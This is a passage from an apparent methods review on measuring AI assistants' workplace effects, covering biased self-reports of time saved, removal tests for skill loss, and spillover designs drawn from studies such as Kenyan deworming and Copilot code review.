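Self-selection affects the studies differently. Volunteers for the Copilot trial may have been unusually keen, so the result may not apply to other staff, but the comparison between volunteers with and without a licence is fair because licences were assigned at random. In ActivTrak's analysis, people chose when to start using AI, and some may have started because they had just become busier.

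Some of the findings are compatible because the researchers measured different things. The Copilot logs show less email in the evening, but they wouldn't include ChatGPT use on a phone after dinner. Danish payroll records show no change in paid hours, but people may be doing more in those hours, and most Danish users reported moving saved time to other work. Workdays could therefore be more tiring without being longer. The findings do conflict on whether total working time rises. The evidence that it does is weaker, because it comes from one company without a comparison group and from time diaries that don't record AI use.

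### Why people's estimates of time saved are unreliable

Asking people how much time AI saves them would be much cheaper, but they would have to estimate how long the same work would have taken without AI, which they never experienced. The programmers in METR's study believed that AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, found a similar error in ordinary people doing simple tasks. They ran three experiments with 2,691 participants, using 24 tasks that take less than five minutes, such as arithmetic or naming Olympic medalists. In one experiment, some participants predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot. Others did the tasks and were randomly assigned to use AI or work without it.

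| Average time per task | Without AI | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Actual | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted well how long tasks would take without AI. Nearly all of their error was in predicting the time with AI, perhaps because they pictured the answer appearing and forgot about writing the prompt and reading the reply. Writing the prompt took 49 seconds on average. AI actually saved 7.5 seconds, a difference small enough to be due to chance, and it made people 10 seconds slower on the easier version of each task.

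An evaluator can't correct this by subtracting the same amount from everyone's answer, because the size of the error depends on the task. If someone's week contains 50 easy tasks and 10 long reports, her estimate might be far too high for the easy tasks and roughly right for the reports. Practice doesn't necessarily help either. In another of the experiments, people who had just done two tasks with AI were more likely than people who had worked alone to think AI was faster. They chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had worked alone.

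These predictions were about very short tasks, so we can't assume that people who have used AI at work for a year overestimate by the same amount. Participants were right that AI would reduce mental effort, but it fell less than they expected, from 2.36 to 1.74 on a seven-point scale. Someone may reasonably prefer an assistant that makes her work easier without making it faster, and a study of the net effect should count that as a gain, but not as saved time. If a survey asks only about time, it can easily mix up the two.

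This also limits what the surveys above can establish. The Danish estimate of 3% and the finding that 85% of users moved saved time to other tasks both rely on workers' own reports. The 85% finding is probably more reliable, since people can remember starting another task, but it assumes that they had saved time.

When researchers have to rely on self-reports, asking people what they did between two and three o'clock yesterday works better than asking how much time AI saved them. If researchers ask this of people with and without a randomly assigned assistant, they can calculate the time saved by comparing the two groups. Memory errors will tend to cancel out if both groups forget in the same way. Comparing a few days of answers with software logs would help to test whether they do, since people with the assistant may under-report the time they spend prompting and checking.

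## Testing skill and persistence once the assistant is removed

Logs and surveys can show what someone does with the time an assistant saves her, but not how well she can still do the work without it. To measure this unassisted performance, researchers take the assistant away and give everyone the same test.

### How a removal test works

Researchers first give everyone a short pretest without AI. They randomly assign people to practise with or without the assistant, then remove it and give both groups the same test. Ideally they test everyone again later, because an immediate test can also reflect tiredness, annoyance at losing the assistant, or answers people still remember. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) proposes such a protocol for tools that help people check facts, with a delayed test on new claims after 7 to 14 days.

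The meaning of a low score depends on what the control group did during practice. Trattner recommends two control groups, one that practises the task alone and one that spends the time on something unrelated. For example, people might score 70% after practising alone and 60% after no practice. If those who practised with AI also score 60%, the AI did not damage their skill, but they missed what practising alone would have taught them. A score of 50% would suggest damage. Most trials include only the group that practises alone. That group is the right comparison for the net effect, since people without an assistant would have done the work themselves, but it can't distinguish lost skill from missed practice.

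Researchers also have to decide whether to tell participants in advance that the AI will be removed. Participants who know may pay more attention to its explanations, while those who lose it unexpectedly may do badly at first because they are surprised. The choice should match the situation the trial represents. A warning makes sense in a trial of exam preparation, because students know when the exam is, but not in a trial of how office workers cope when their software fails unexpectedly.

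If only the treated group loses a panel from its screen, the test also measures the effect of that disruption, so the controls should lose something similar. Most test questions should be new, because controls who worked out an answer during practice may remember it. Any rule for excluding participants should use only information collected before the AI could affect it. For example, excluding people who did badly during practice removes weak controls but keeps weak participants whom the AI helped.

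### Three experiments on fractions and reading

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three short experiments with American adults recruited online. Participants practised either alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and then everyone answered three questions without AI. In the fraction experiments the assistant already had the solution to each problem, so people could type "answer?" and copy the reply. They could skip any question, and their pay did not depend on how many they got right.

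The first experiment had 12 practice problems on fractions. The second had a pretest of three easy fraction problems, followed by 11 practice problems. The third used reading-comprehension questions, one for the pretest and five for practice.

| Final test without AI | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Solved, after practice with AI | 57% | 71% | 76% |
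| Solved, controls | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Skipped, after practice with AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped, controls | 11% | 7% | 1% |

All the differences between groups are statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second fractions experiment (p = 0.24).

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, to remove people who couldn't do basic fractions, but participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. Together with an attention check, the rule removed 26% of the controls (43 of 163) but only 3% of the AI group (6 of 191).

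If the two groups started out alike, the AI group kept about 44 people whom the rule would have removed from the control group. Suppose those 44 could solve only 10% of the test questions, with or without AI practice, and everyone else could solve 74%. The AI group would then average 59%, so the rule would create a 15-point gap even if AI had no effect.

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues excluded people based on the pretest, which everyone took before seeing the AI. This removed 12% of the AI group and 13% of the controls. They also gave the controls a sidebar of solutions they had already seen, then removed it before the test so both groups lost a panel. The gap shrank to 6 points (confidence interval roughly 1 to 12), or about one extra unsolved problem for every six people. Among people who had solved all three pretest problems, the gap was 7 points.

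Two details of the second experiment may still have favoured the controls. The instructions encouraged the controls, but not the AI group, to use pen and paper and take their time, so more of the controls may have had paper ready for the test. One of the three test problems, (2/3 + 1/4) × 3/5, had appeared during practice, when the controls had to work it out for themselves. Surprise at losing the assistant is a less likely explanation, because the AI group knew from the start that it would be unavailable for some problems, although not which ones.

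Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence that is independent of ability, but people also skip questions they don't know how to answer, so a group that has practised less may skip more without being less persistent. Participants also lost nothing by skipping. A stronger test would pay participants for correct answers and record how long they try before giving up, including on a task they had not practised.

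### People who asked for answers and people who asked for hints

At the end of the second fractions experiment, people in the AI group reported how they had used the assistant.

| Reported use | People | Solved on final test | Skipped on final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Controls, who had no AI | 277 | 77% | 7% |

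These results don't show that asking for hints protects people's skills, because participants chose how to use the assistant. Liu and colleagues caution that the differences are not necessarily causal. People who ignored the AI practised without help, much as the controls did, yet they scored 12 points higher on the test. Help from the AI can't explain that difference, so the people who chose to work alone were probably more able or more motivated. A similar difference in ability or motivation could account for the whole 11-point gap between those who asked for answers and those who asked for hints.

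The groups had similar pretest scores, but its three easy problems are a poor measure of how hard someone will work on a difficult one. To find out whether hints are better, researchers would have to randomly assign some people an assistant that gives hints but withholds answers.

### School mathematics and programming

In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4 as an aid to mathematics practice. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms at a Turkish high school attended four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some students practised with ordinary GPT-4, some with a version designed to give hints without revealing the answer, and others without AI.

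KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reported that students with the ordinary version solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI, but scored 17% worse on a later test without it. Students with the hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems and matched the students without AI on the test. The assistant's design made a large difference, which self-selection can't explain. But the better design only avoided a loss in test scores, even though the practice results alone would have suggested that it more than doubled students' ability.

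Asking the students would not have corrected this mistake. Those who used AI overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, studied adults learning a tool they might need at work. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that was new to all of them, and told them to work as fast as they could. A randomly chosen half had access to GPT-4o, which could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

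InfoQ (2026) reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without it. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. This study and the Turkish one both reported a loss of "17%", but the figures are calculated differently. The programmers scored 17 percentage points below their controls, which is about a quarter of the controls' average, while the students scored 17% below their controls' average.

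Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of every session and identified six ways of using the AI. Average quiz scores were between 24% and 39% for the three approaches in which people left most of the thinking to the AI, and between 65% and 86% for the three in which they asked for explanations or worked through the concepts. Participants chose these approaches themselves, and only about four people used each one, so the scores can at best suggest what a larger trial could test.

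Nobody in this study knew Trio beforehand, so nobody could lose skill in it. The AI group learned less about it in the same session. That could matter a great deal to a company training new staff, but it doesn't show that an experienced Trio programmer would get worse by using AI.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

Budzyń and co-authors (2025) looked for a loss of skill among 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, summarizes the results. In the three months before the centres introduced AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of those done without AI. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval of 1.6 to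 10.5.

The doctors were doing their normal work and the outcome matters to patients, but the design is weaker than a randomized trial. The researchers compared two periods without a control group, so differences between the patients in each period, seasonal variation or a trend already under way could explain some or all of the fall.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) measured how often 13 Norwegian endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. The study covered 5,013 colonoscopies.

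| Colonoscopies with a polyp found | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection rate after the AI was removed differed significantly from its rate before AI. Detection may still have declined. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors gained well over a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss. This study had no group without AI either.

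The two results could both be right. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI with other patients when they did their unassisted colonoscopies, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. If doctors regain their old habits soon after they stop using AI, a test after removal can miss a loss that affects patients while doctors are still using AI on some days and not on others. A randomized trial could check this by giving AI to half of the doctors and scheduling unassisted days for all of them throughout the trial.

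### Trials that found no average loss, or a gain

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, October 2026) used puzzles from Othello, a board game in which players try to cover the board with discs of their own colour. One group of 111 people played the end of a game with help from GPT-5.5, which had access to the best next move, and then played two similar endings alone. Another 100 people played all three without AI.

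People with AI finished the assisted game with an average of 27.3 discs, and people without it finished with 21.5. In the later games, the group that had used AI averaged 0.25 more discs than the group that had never had it, with a confidence interval from 0.58 fewer to 1.09 more. This is not a reliable difference, but the trial does rule out an average loss of more than about 0.2 standard deviations, roughly the loss Liu and colleagues estimated in their second fractions experiment.

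Among the AI users, however, those who did better with the assistant tended to do worse without it (the correlation was −0.31). This can happen without any average loss, as an invented example shows. Suppose people who never use AI average 28 discs. Half of the AI users copy its moves, scoring 32 with help and 27 without. The other half argue with it, scoring 23 with help and 29 without. The AI users' unassisted average is still 28, but an employer who promoted the players with the best assisted scores would choose those who had learned least.

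Something like this may have happened. People who asked for the next move tended to score higher with the assistant and lower without it. Those who explained their own reasoning in at least 40% of their messages later held 1.8 more discs than the group without AI. As with the fractions, people chose how to talk to the assistant, so the better players may have been the ones inclined to think aloud. Li and colleagues also required at least five messages during the assisted game, which may have led people to discuss more than they otherwise would have.

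Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, found a difference in speed that a test of accuracy alone would have missed. They randomly assigned 124 people to practise logic puzzles with no AI, with cheap hints or with more expensive hints. Each hint revealed the correct position of one object. On the final puzzles, without hints, all three groups were about equally accurate, but people who had been offered cheap hints took 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those without AI and 87 for those offered expensive hints.

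The slower answers after cheap hints could reflect weaker skill, although the group offered expensive hints showed no such loss. The researchers also excluded eight people whose account of their AI use didn't match the logs. These exclusions probably came mainly from the groups with AI, so the study has a milder version of the problem in Liu and colleagues' first experiment.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Contractor and Reyes (2026) in which 211 people worked under supervision, and access to an assistant raised their later unaided scores by 0.27 standard deviations. It also describes a trial by Fan and co-authors (2025) with 117 people, in which ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to how much the writers learned or could apply elsewhere.

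Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, gave 274 people mathematics problems with hints from ChatGPT, hints from human tutors, or no help. Only the group with ChatGPT's hints learned significantly more than the group without help. In the Argentine email trial, less educated participants also did better on follow-up questions after they no longer had the assistant.

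A null result from a small study deserves less weight. In *Efficiency Without Cognitive Change*, Benítez, Ceballos and colleagues (2025) had 30 adults do puzzles and reading tasks twice a week for four weeks, half of them with ChatGPT. The two groups' scores on standard tests of reasoning and vocabulary changed by similar amounts. But with 15 people in each group, a simple comparison of final scores would reliably detect only a difference of about one standard deviation or more, which is several times the loss in the second fractions experiment. Trattner recommends choosing in advance the largest difference that would not matter, and claiming "no effect" only if the confidence interval excludes anything larger.

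The trials differ too much for their average result to be meaningful, but they suggest a pattern. Losses appeared when people could get complete answers and the controls were practising exactly what the test required. Gains were more common when the assistant explained something that the controls had no other way to learn. No trial of this kind has yet varied both features, so this pattern is still a hypothesis. The Othello result is a partial exception because that assistant also gave out answers.

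### Effects after days or months

Liu and colleagues tested people within minutes of removing the AI, so their results can't show whether the loss lasted until the next day. The best evidence from randomized trials on lasting effects is mixed. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, most of the gain remained a week later. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Barcaui (2025) in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework showed a lasting loss.

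Most of the evidence on whether effects add up over many sessions is not experimental. Trattner describes a working paper in which Strömberg and co-authors (2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary students for 30 months. After students adopted AI, their homework scores rose and their closed-book exam scores fell, and they later did worse on entrance exams. The estimates come from comparing early and late adopters, so they may exaggerate the loss if students turned to AI just as they began to struggle.

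Aviation has a longer history of automation. A 2014 study by Casner and co-authors, which Trattner also cites, found that pilots' rarely practised skills had deteriorated in automated cockpits, especially mental skills such as navigating and recalling procedures. Their hand-flying skills had held up better. An assistant could therefore erode some skills but not others within the same job, and a test that combined them into one score could miss the loss.

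Delayed tests are expensive because researchers must recruit extra people to make up for dropouts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 6-point loss with a test as short as Liu and colleagues', they would need about 1,000 people to take the delayed test. If a fifth of participants failed to return, they would need to recruit about 1,260. A longer test would measure each person more precisely, so researchers could recruit fewer people. Those who found the first test hardest may also be the least willing to come back, so Trattner recommends checking how much the result would change under different assumptions about the missing scores.

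Lasting effects are a nuisance in a crossover trial, but here researchers want to measure them. They will be harder to detect if controls use ChatGPT between the tests. Recording how quickly people recover would also help, because a loss that disappears after an afternoon of practice is much less serious than one that takes a year of retraining to reverse.

### If the assistant is always available

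Someone could accept that all the losses described above are real and still not mind them. Few people worry about being slow at long division, because they have calculators. If a worker will always have her assistant, an unassisted test measures her in a situation she will never face. This objection implies that the loss of skill may not matter, a question that comes before how to weigh the loss against the time saved.

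One reply is that people need skill to check the assistant's work, which is why Shen and Tamkin chose questions about reading and debugging code. Suppose an assistant makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 tasks. If a well-practised reviewer catches 12 of them and a less practised one catches 8, the less practised reviewer lets four more through. This reply weakens as assistants improve. If the assistant made one mistake in 1,000 tasks and each reviewer caught the same share as before, the less practised one would miss only one more mistake in every 5,000 tasks. Automatic tests or a second AI may also catch errors that neither reviewer would notice, and a reviewer who is less accurate than the assistant can make things worse by overruling it. The reply is strongest where mistakes are serious and the reviewer has information the software lacks.

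The quiz on Trio did not directly test whether lost skill matters when people still have the assistant, because it measured their knowledge without any tools. Researchers could test this by planting errors in an assistant's output and letting everyone use the assistant while looking for them. If people who had practised with AI still caught fewer errors than those who had practised alone, the loss of skill would matter even with the assistant available.

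People sometimes have to work without an assistant because it fails, becomes too expensive, or would break a client's rules on confidential documents. For most office work, this is a weak reason to keep up the skill of working unaided. Someone whose assistant is down for 10 hours a year, and who has become 20% less productive without it, loses the equivalent of 2 hours of work a year. She could also switch to another assistant or wait until tomorrow. A pilot or a surgeon can't wait, so even a rare failure may justify keeping up the skill through regular practice without the assistant, which may sacrifice far less than giving it up.

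Liu and colleagues emphasize a third reply, that people build some skills on others. A child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, whether or not she has a calculator. This is plausible for children, but the experiments by Liu and colleagues tested adults, most of whom had presumably finished learning algebra or given up on it. The experiments also did not test whether anyone found the next skill harder to learn. Some skills that once seemed essential, such as using a slide rule, stop being so when tools improve. The lower entrance-exam scores in China fit the idea that skills build on each other, but students take those exams without AI, so someone who thinks unassisted scores are irrelevant can dismiss them too.

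A fairer test would compare students who had practised fractions with AI to students who had practised alone. Both groups would then learn algebra and could use AI throughout the course and its exam. If the group that had practised with AI still did worse, permanent access to the assistant would not have made up for the missing skill in fractions.

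## Measuring effects on coworkers and competitors

An AI assistant can become less valuable to a worker once her coworkers have it too, even if she keeps all her skills. Her reports may stand out if she is the only person on her team with AI, but when everyone has it, her reports look like everyone else's and she has more reports to read. The assistant can also become more valuable as coworkers adopt it. If it writes clear notes, for example, it may help her more when her coworkers' notes are clear too. Each person's result depends partly on who else has the assistant, which the no-interference assumption rules out.

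### Four effects, first defined for vaccines

Epidemiologists have long faced this problem with vaccines. The biostatisticians Hudgens and Halloran (2008) defined four effects for such cases. Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2017) adapted them to economists' methods in *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference*.

Suppose people in teams with no AI produce 100 units of work each. In teams where a random half have AI, those with it produce 112 and their teammates without it produce 94, perhaps because the teammates spend time checking the extra drafts. In teams where everyone has AI, the average is 103. Let *Y*(1, *p*) be the average output of people with AI in teams where a share *p* (the team's saturation) have it, and *Y*(0, *p*) the average output of their teammates without it.

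| Effect | Formula | Half-treated teams |
|---|---|---|
| Direct: people with AI against their teammates without it | *Y*(1, *p*) − *Y*(0, *p*) | 112 − 94 = 18 |
| Spillover: people without AI against people in no-AI teams | *Y*(0, *p*) − *Y*(0, 0) | 94 − 100 = −6 |
| Total: people with AI against people in no-AI teams | *Y*(1, *p*) − *Y*(0, 0) | 112 − 100 = 12 |
| Overall: everyone in the team against people in no-AI teams | *pY*(1, *p*) + (1 − *p*)*Y*(0, *p*) − *Y*(0, 0) | 103 − 100 = 3 |

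Hudgens and Halloran call the spillover the indirect effect. The total effect is the sum of the direct and indirect effects, and it describes only the people who have AI.

A trial that compared teammates with and without AI would measure a gain of 18, but giving everyone AI gains only 3. Giving it to half of the team also gains 3, so the second half of the licences adds nothing. The people without AI would still have good reason to ask for it, since they produce 94 while their teammates produce 112. An employer who judged the assistant by how many people wanted it could easily buy twice as many licences as needed.

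Helpful spillovers cause the opposite mistake, as when the borrowed templates made a saving of 10 minutes look like 6.

### Randomizing twice

To estimate all four effects, researchers randomize in two stages. They first randomly assign each team a saturation, which is the share of its members who will get the assistant, and then randomly choose those members. With 60 teams, they might give the assistant to nobody in 20 teams, half of each team in another 20, and everyone in the remaining 20.

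Researchers would learn less if they left out some of these teams. With only half-treated teams, they would find only the 18. With only no-AI and all-AI teams, they would correctly find that full rollout gains 3, but not that a partial rollout hurts the people left out.

The design assumes that spillovers stay within teams. If the no-AI teams share code reviewers with the teams that use AI, their output is no longer a reliable baseline. Randomizing whole departments may solve this, but it leaves fewer groups to compare.

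Baird and colleagues also assume that average output depends on how many people have the assistant, not on which people have it. That assumption may be wrong for AI. Giving the assistant to five junior programmers could send a lot of extra code to the senior ones, while giving it to five senior programmers might not. Researchers can test this by randomizing separately within each role.

The saturation that researchers assign can also differ from the true one. Baird and colleagues cite a study that offered a programme to 80% of the households in its sample but sampled only one household in four, so the true saturation was 20%. If two of the four volunteers in a team of 12 get an assistant, the assigned saturation is 50% but the true one is 17%. And if 60% of staff already use a chatbot of their own, a "no-AI" team has a true saturation of 60%.

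### Deworming schoolchildren in Kenya

*Worms* (Miguel and Kremer, 2004) is probably the best-known study of spillovers in economics. It covered 75 primary schools in western Kenya with more than 30,000 pupils, many of whom had intestinal worms. Worms spread through soil and water, so treating one child can protect others. A nonprofit gave free deworming drugs to 25 of the schools from 1998, another 25 from 1999 and the rest from 2001. The researchers assigned schools to these groups by taking every third school from alphabetical lists, which is close to random but not fully random.

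Earlier trials had randomized pupils within schools. Miguel and Kremer point out that such trials underestimate the benefit twice, because they leave out untreated pupils' gains and then subtract them from treated pupils' gains. In one earlier trial, heavy whipworm infections fell by 95% among treated pupils and by 43% among those given a placebo. Some of the fall in the placebo group may have been natural recovery, since the trial had selected children with heavy infections.

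Randomizing by school avoided the problem within each school, and absenteeism fell by about a quarter. To look for spillovers between schools, Miguel and Kremer compared schools that happened to have more treated pupils nearby with schools that had fewer. They reported lower infection and better attendance in neighbouring schools, but no improvement in test scores.

More than a decade later, epidemiologists reanalysed the data. According to the charity evaluator GiveWell, they found that the original code had counted only the pupils in the 12 nearest schools when it estimated effects on neighbours. The table shows the estimates before and after correction, as reported in *The Case for Mass Treatment of Intestinal Helminths in Endemic Areas* (Hicks, Kremer and Miguel, 2015).

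| Change in percentage points | Infection, original | Infection, corrected | School participation, original | School participation, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment schools compared with others | −25 | −31 | +5.5 | +5.5 |
| Untreated pupils in treatment schools | −12 | −18 | +5.6 | +5.6 |
| Schools within 3 km | −11 | −9 | +2.9 | +2.3 |
| Schools 3 to 6 km away | −10 | −5 | −1 | −4 |

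The two sides described these corrections differently. Aiken, Davey and colleagues concluded in *Re-analysis of health and educational impacts of a school-based deworming programme* that the effect on infection in other schools was no longer statistically significant. Hicks and colleagues, who include both original authors, replied that the effect within 3 km was still significant and that only its reach had shrunk. Both can be true, because the estimate for the outer ring is so imprecise that including it makes the combined effect uncertain. For school participation, neither corrected estimate for neighbouring schools is significant at the 5% level.

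Davey, Aiken and colleagues then reanalysed the trial with different statistical methods, which extended the dispute to the direct benefits. Hicks and colleagues objected that this analysis split the trial into two years, gave small schools as much weight as large ones, counted some pupils as treated before anyone had received a pill, and ignored spillovers. They argued that the effect on attendance stops being statistically significant only when several of these choices are combined. When they compared only the schools treated in both years with those treated in neither, they found a gain in attendance of 5.9 percentage points (p = 0.036).

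The gain in attendance at treated schools therefore seems better supported than the gain at neighbouring ones. Because the choice between 3 and 6 km matters so much here, anyone studying spillovers from AI should decide which coworkers count as neighbours before seeing the data.

The second row of the table is the most relevant to AI trials. Untreated pupils in treatment schools gained 5.6 points of attendance, about as much as the average gain for a treated school. A trial that compared treated and untreated pupils in the same school might therefore have found that deworming had no effect on attendance. This row is weaker evidence than the first because nobody randomized pupils within schools, a problem that a two-stage design would have avoided. The untreated pupils included older girls, whom deworming programmes then excluded in case the drugs caused birth defects.

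### Job placement in France

Crépon and co-authors (2013) used a two-stage design to test intensive job-search help for young, educated job seekers in France. They randomly assigned each of 235 local labour markets a share of eligible job seekers to be offered help (0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%), then randomly chose which job seekers in each market would get the offer.

After eight months, people offered job-search help were more likely to have a stable job than people who weren't. But the gain did not last, and part of it came from displacing eligible job seekers who had not been offered help, especially where jobs were scarce. The programme had little net benefit. Job-search help may not create any jobs, so it can work like the better nets in the fishing example, which let some fishermen catch more only because the others caught less.

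Even a design like this can miss some of the people who lose out. Baird and colleagues note that the registered job seekers in the French study were only a small portion of the unemployed people in each area. If some of the jobs the participants got would otherwise have gone to people outside the study, its data would make the programme look better than it was.

### What it costs to vary saturation

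The misleading figure in the team example also takes the fewest participants to measure. Suppose individual output has a standard deviation of 20 units, and differences between teams account for a tenth of the variance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the 18-unit gap between teammates, researchers would need about 35 people, or four teams of ten with half of each team given the assistant. To have the same chance of detecting the 3-unit gain from full rollout, they would need about 265 teams, or 2,650 people.

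Teams cost so much precision because teammates' results resemble each other, so ten people on one team provide less information than ten people on ten teams. Baird and colleagues worked out how much more precision researchers lose by using several saturations. For the average effect on people given the treatment, compared with people in untreated groups, the squared standard error is

SE² = (*V*/*nC*) × [*nρ*(1/(*ψ*(1 − *ψ*)) + (1 − *ψ*)*η*²/*μ*²) + (1 − *ρ*)(1/*μ* + 1/*ψ*)]

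There are *C* teams of *n* people, and *V* is the variance of output. The intra-cluster correlation *ρ* is the share of that variance between teams. *ψ* is the share of teams with no AI, *μ* is the share of all participants with AI, and *η*² is the variance of saturation among the teams that have some AI. The formula assumes that the treatment and spillover effects are the same at every saturation above zero.

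If all of those teams have the same saturation, *η*² is zero. Spreading the saturations out raises *η*², which raises the standard error. The increase is larger when teammates' results are more alike, because *η*² is multiplied by *ρ*.

Baird and colleagues calculated standard errors for 100 groups of ten people with an intra-cluster correlation of 0.1. The table converts these standard errors into the smallest effects researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting in the team example.

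| Saturations used | Effect on people with AI | Spillover on people without AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 100% | 4.9 units | Can't be estimated |
| 0 and 50% | 5.4 units | 5.4 units |
| 0, 21% and 88% | 5.8 units | 6.1 units |
| 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% | 6.3 units | 6.7 units |

The third design's standard errors are 7 to 13% larger than the second's, so researchers would need roughly 15 to 28% more teams to keep the same precision, but they could learn whether the effects change as more people get AI. The last row uses the French study's saturations, which also let researchers test whether the effects level off, but with only 100 teams they would have about a 30% chance of missing a spillover of 6 units.

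The no-AI teams should make up a large share of the sample because both columns are compared with them. In the second design, it is best to leave about 45% of teams without AI.

An employer that will give the assistant either to everyone or to nobody can use the first design, which is the most precise and directly measures the effect of full rollout. Varying the saturation is worthwhile if the employer might buy licences for only some staff, or wants to know whether staff without a licence are worse off as a result.

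### Designing for overlapping groups

Most workplaces don't divide neatly into teams. A programmer may send code to three reviewers who each also review for people in other departments. *Robust Signal Maximization in Spillover Experiments* (Borusyak, Hull and Munro, 2026) proposes a way to design trials for such networks.

Suppose each reviewer checks the code of ten programmers, and researchers want to know how the programmers' use of AI affects the reviewers. If a coin toss decides whether each programmer gets AI, most reviewers will have about five programmers with it. The standard deviation of the share with AI across reviewers will be only 16 percentage points. If the researchers instead give AI to two of the ten programmers for half of the reviewers and to eight for the other half, the standard deviation rises to 30 points. That wider variation would roughly halve the standard error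 of the estimated effect on reviewers if nothing else changed.

When reviewers share programmers, grouping people like this gives several reviewers almost the same exposure, so anything else they have in common, such as a difficult project, can distort the comparison. Borusyak and colleagues choose the assignment that best balances making exposure vary widely against spreading that variation across many unrelated people. They also adjust the estimate for each person's expected exposure, given her place in the network.

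In simulations based on a study of Chinese farmers deciding whether to buy weather insurance and on the Kenyan deworming trial, the method improved precision over independent coin tosses and a simpler estimator. The gain was equivalent to increasing the sample by 50 to 100% or more. The method requires researchers to know at least roughly who affects whom before the trial, and it assumes that each additional treated contact has the same effect. That assumption would fail for a reviewer who copes easily with three AI users but not with eight.

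### Experienced programmers after Copilot

Code review is the best-studied spillover from AI at work. Chen and Stratton found that code review absorbed some of the gains from coding agents in firms. Xu, Medappa and colleagues looked for a similar effect in Microsoft's open-source projects in *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (2025). They studied the year before and the year after the first release of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, in June 2021. Copilot officially supported only five programming languages at first, so they compared 1,186 contributors who used those languages with 513 who used others.

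The most active quarter of contributors did 6.5% more reviews of other people's code and made 19% fewer commits (saved changes to a project's code). The least active quarter made 43.5% more commits and submitted 17.7% more changes for review. Submitted changes also needed 2.4% more rework before the projects accepted them. Xu and colleagues conclude that Copilot helped less experienced people contribute and left experts with more checking to do.

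The extra reviewing probably doesn't fully explain the fall in experts' output. Before Copilot, these experts averaged 976 commits and 166 reviews a year. Xu and colleagues estimate that each then did about 10 more reviews and made 164 fewer commits. Each extra review would have to take as long as about 16 commits to explain the whole drop in commits. The experts also submitted only about 9 fewer changes for review, out of 160, so part of that drop may come from saving work in fewer, larger commits.

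The study was also not randomized, and the researchers could not see who used Copilot. In the analysis that pooled all contributors, the difference in reviewing between experts and others was significant only at the 10% level. Xu and colleagues defined experts by how much they had committed in the year before the release, and people picked for an unusually busy year tend to slow down afterwards. Comparing them with experts in other languages removes this problem only if both groups would have slowed down equally.

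In projects using languages Copilot supported, submitted changes nonetheless rose by 4.3% and lines of code added by 17.7%, compared with other projects. These figures are closer to an overall effect because they include the experts' decline. However, more code isn't necessarily more value. Copilot in 2021 also mostly suggested the next few lines, so the net effect could be quite different with current agents.

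### Job applicants with AI-written cover letters

Competitors can affect each other without working together. Cui, Dias and Ye (2026), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for short jobs such as building a web page. In April 2023 the site gave members on its more expensive plans a tool that wrote a cover letter for any job in one click. Employers could not see who had used it. The data cover 5.8 million applications for about 114,000 jobs, an average of 51 applications per job.

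Access to the tool made letters match the job descriptions more closely. It also raised an applicant's chance of a callback by an estimated 0.38 percentage points, or 5.2% of the earlier rate. Cui and colleagues call this gain only suggestive, because it could disappear if applicants with and without access were already on slightly different trends.

After the tool's release, the association between having a well-matched letter and getting a callback fell by 52%. It fell by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for letters written without it, so people who still wrote their own letters seem to have benefited less from doing so. Employers gave more weight to applicants' past reviews on the site, which favours established workers over newcomers.

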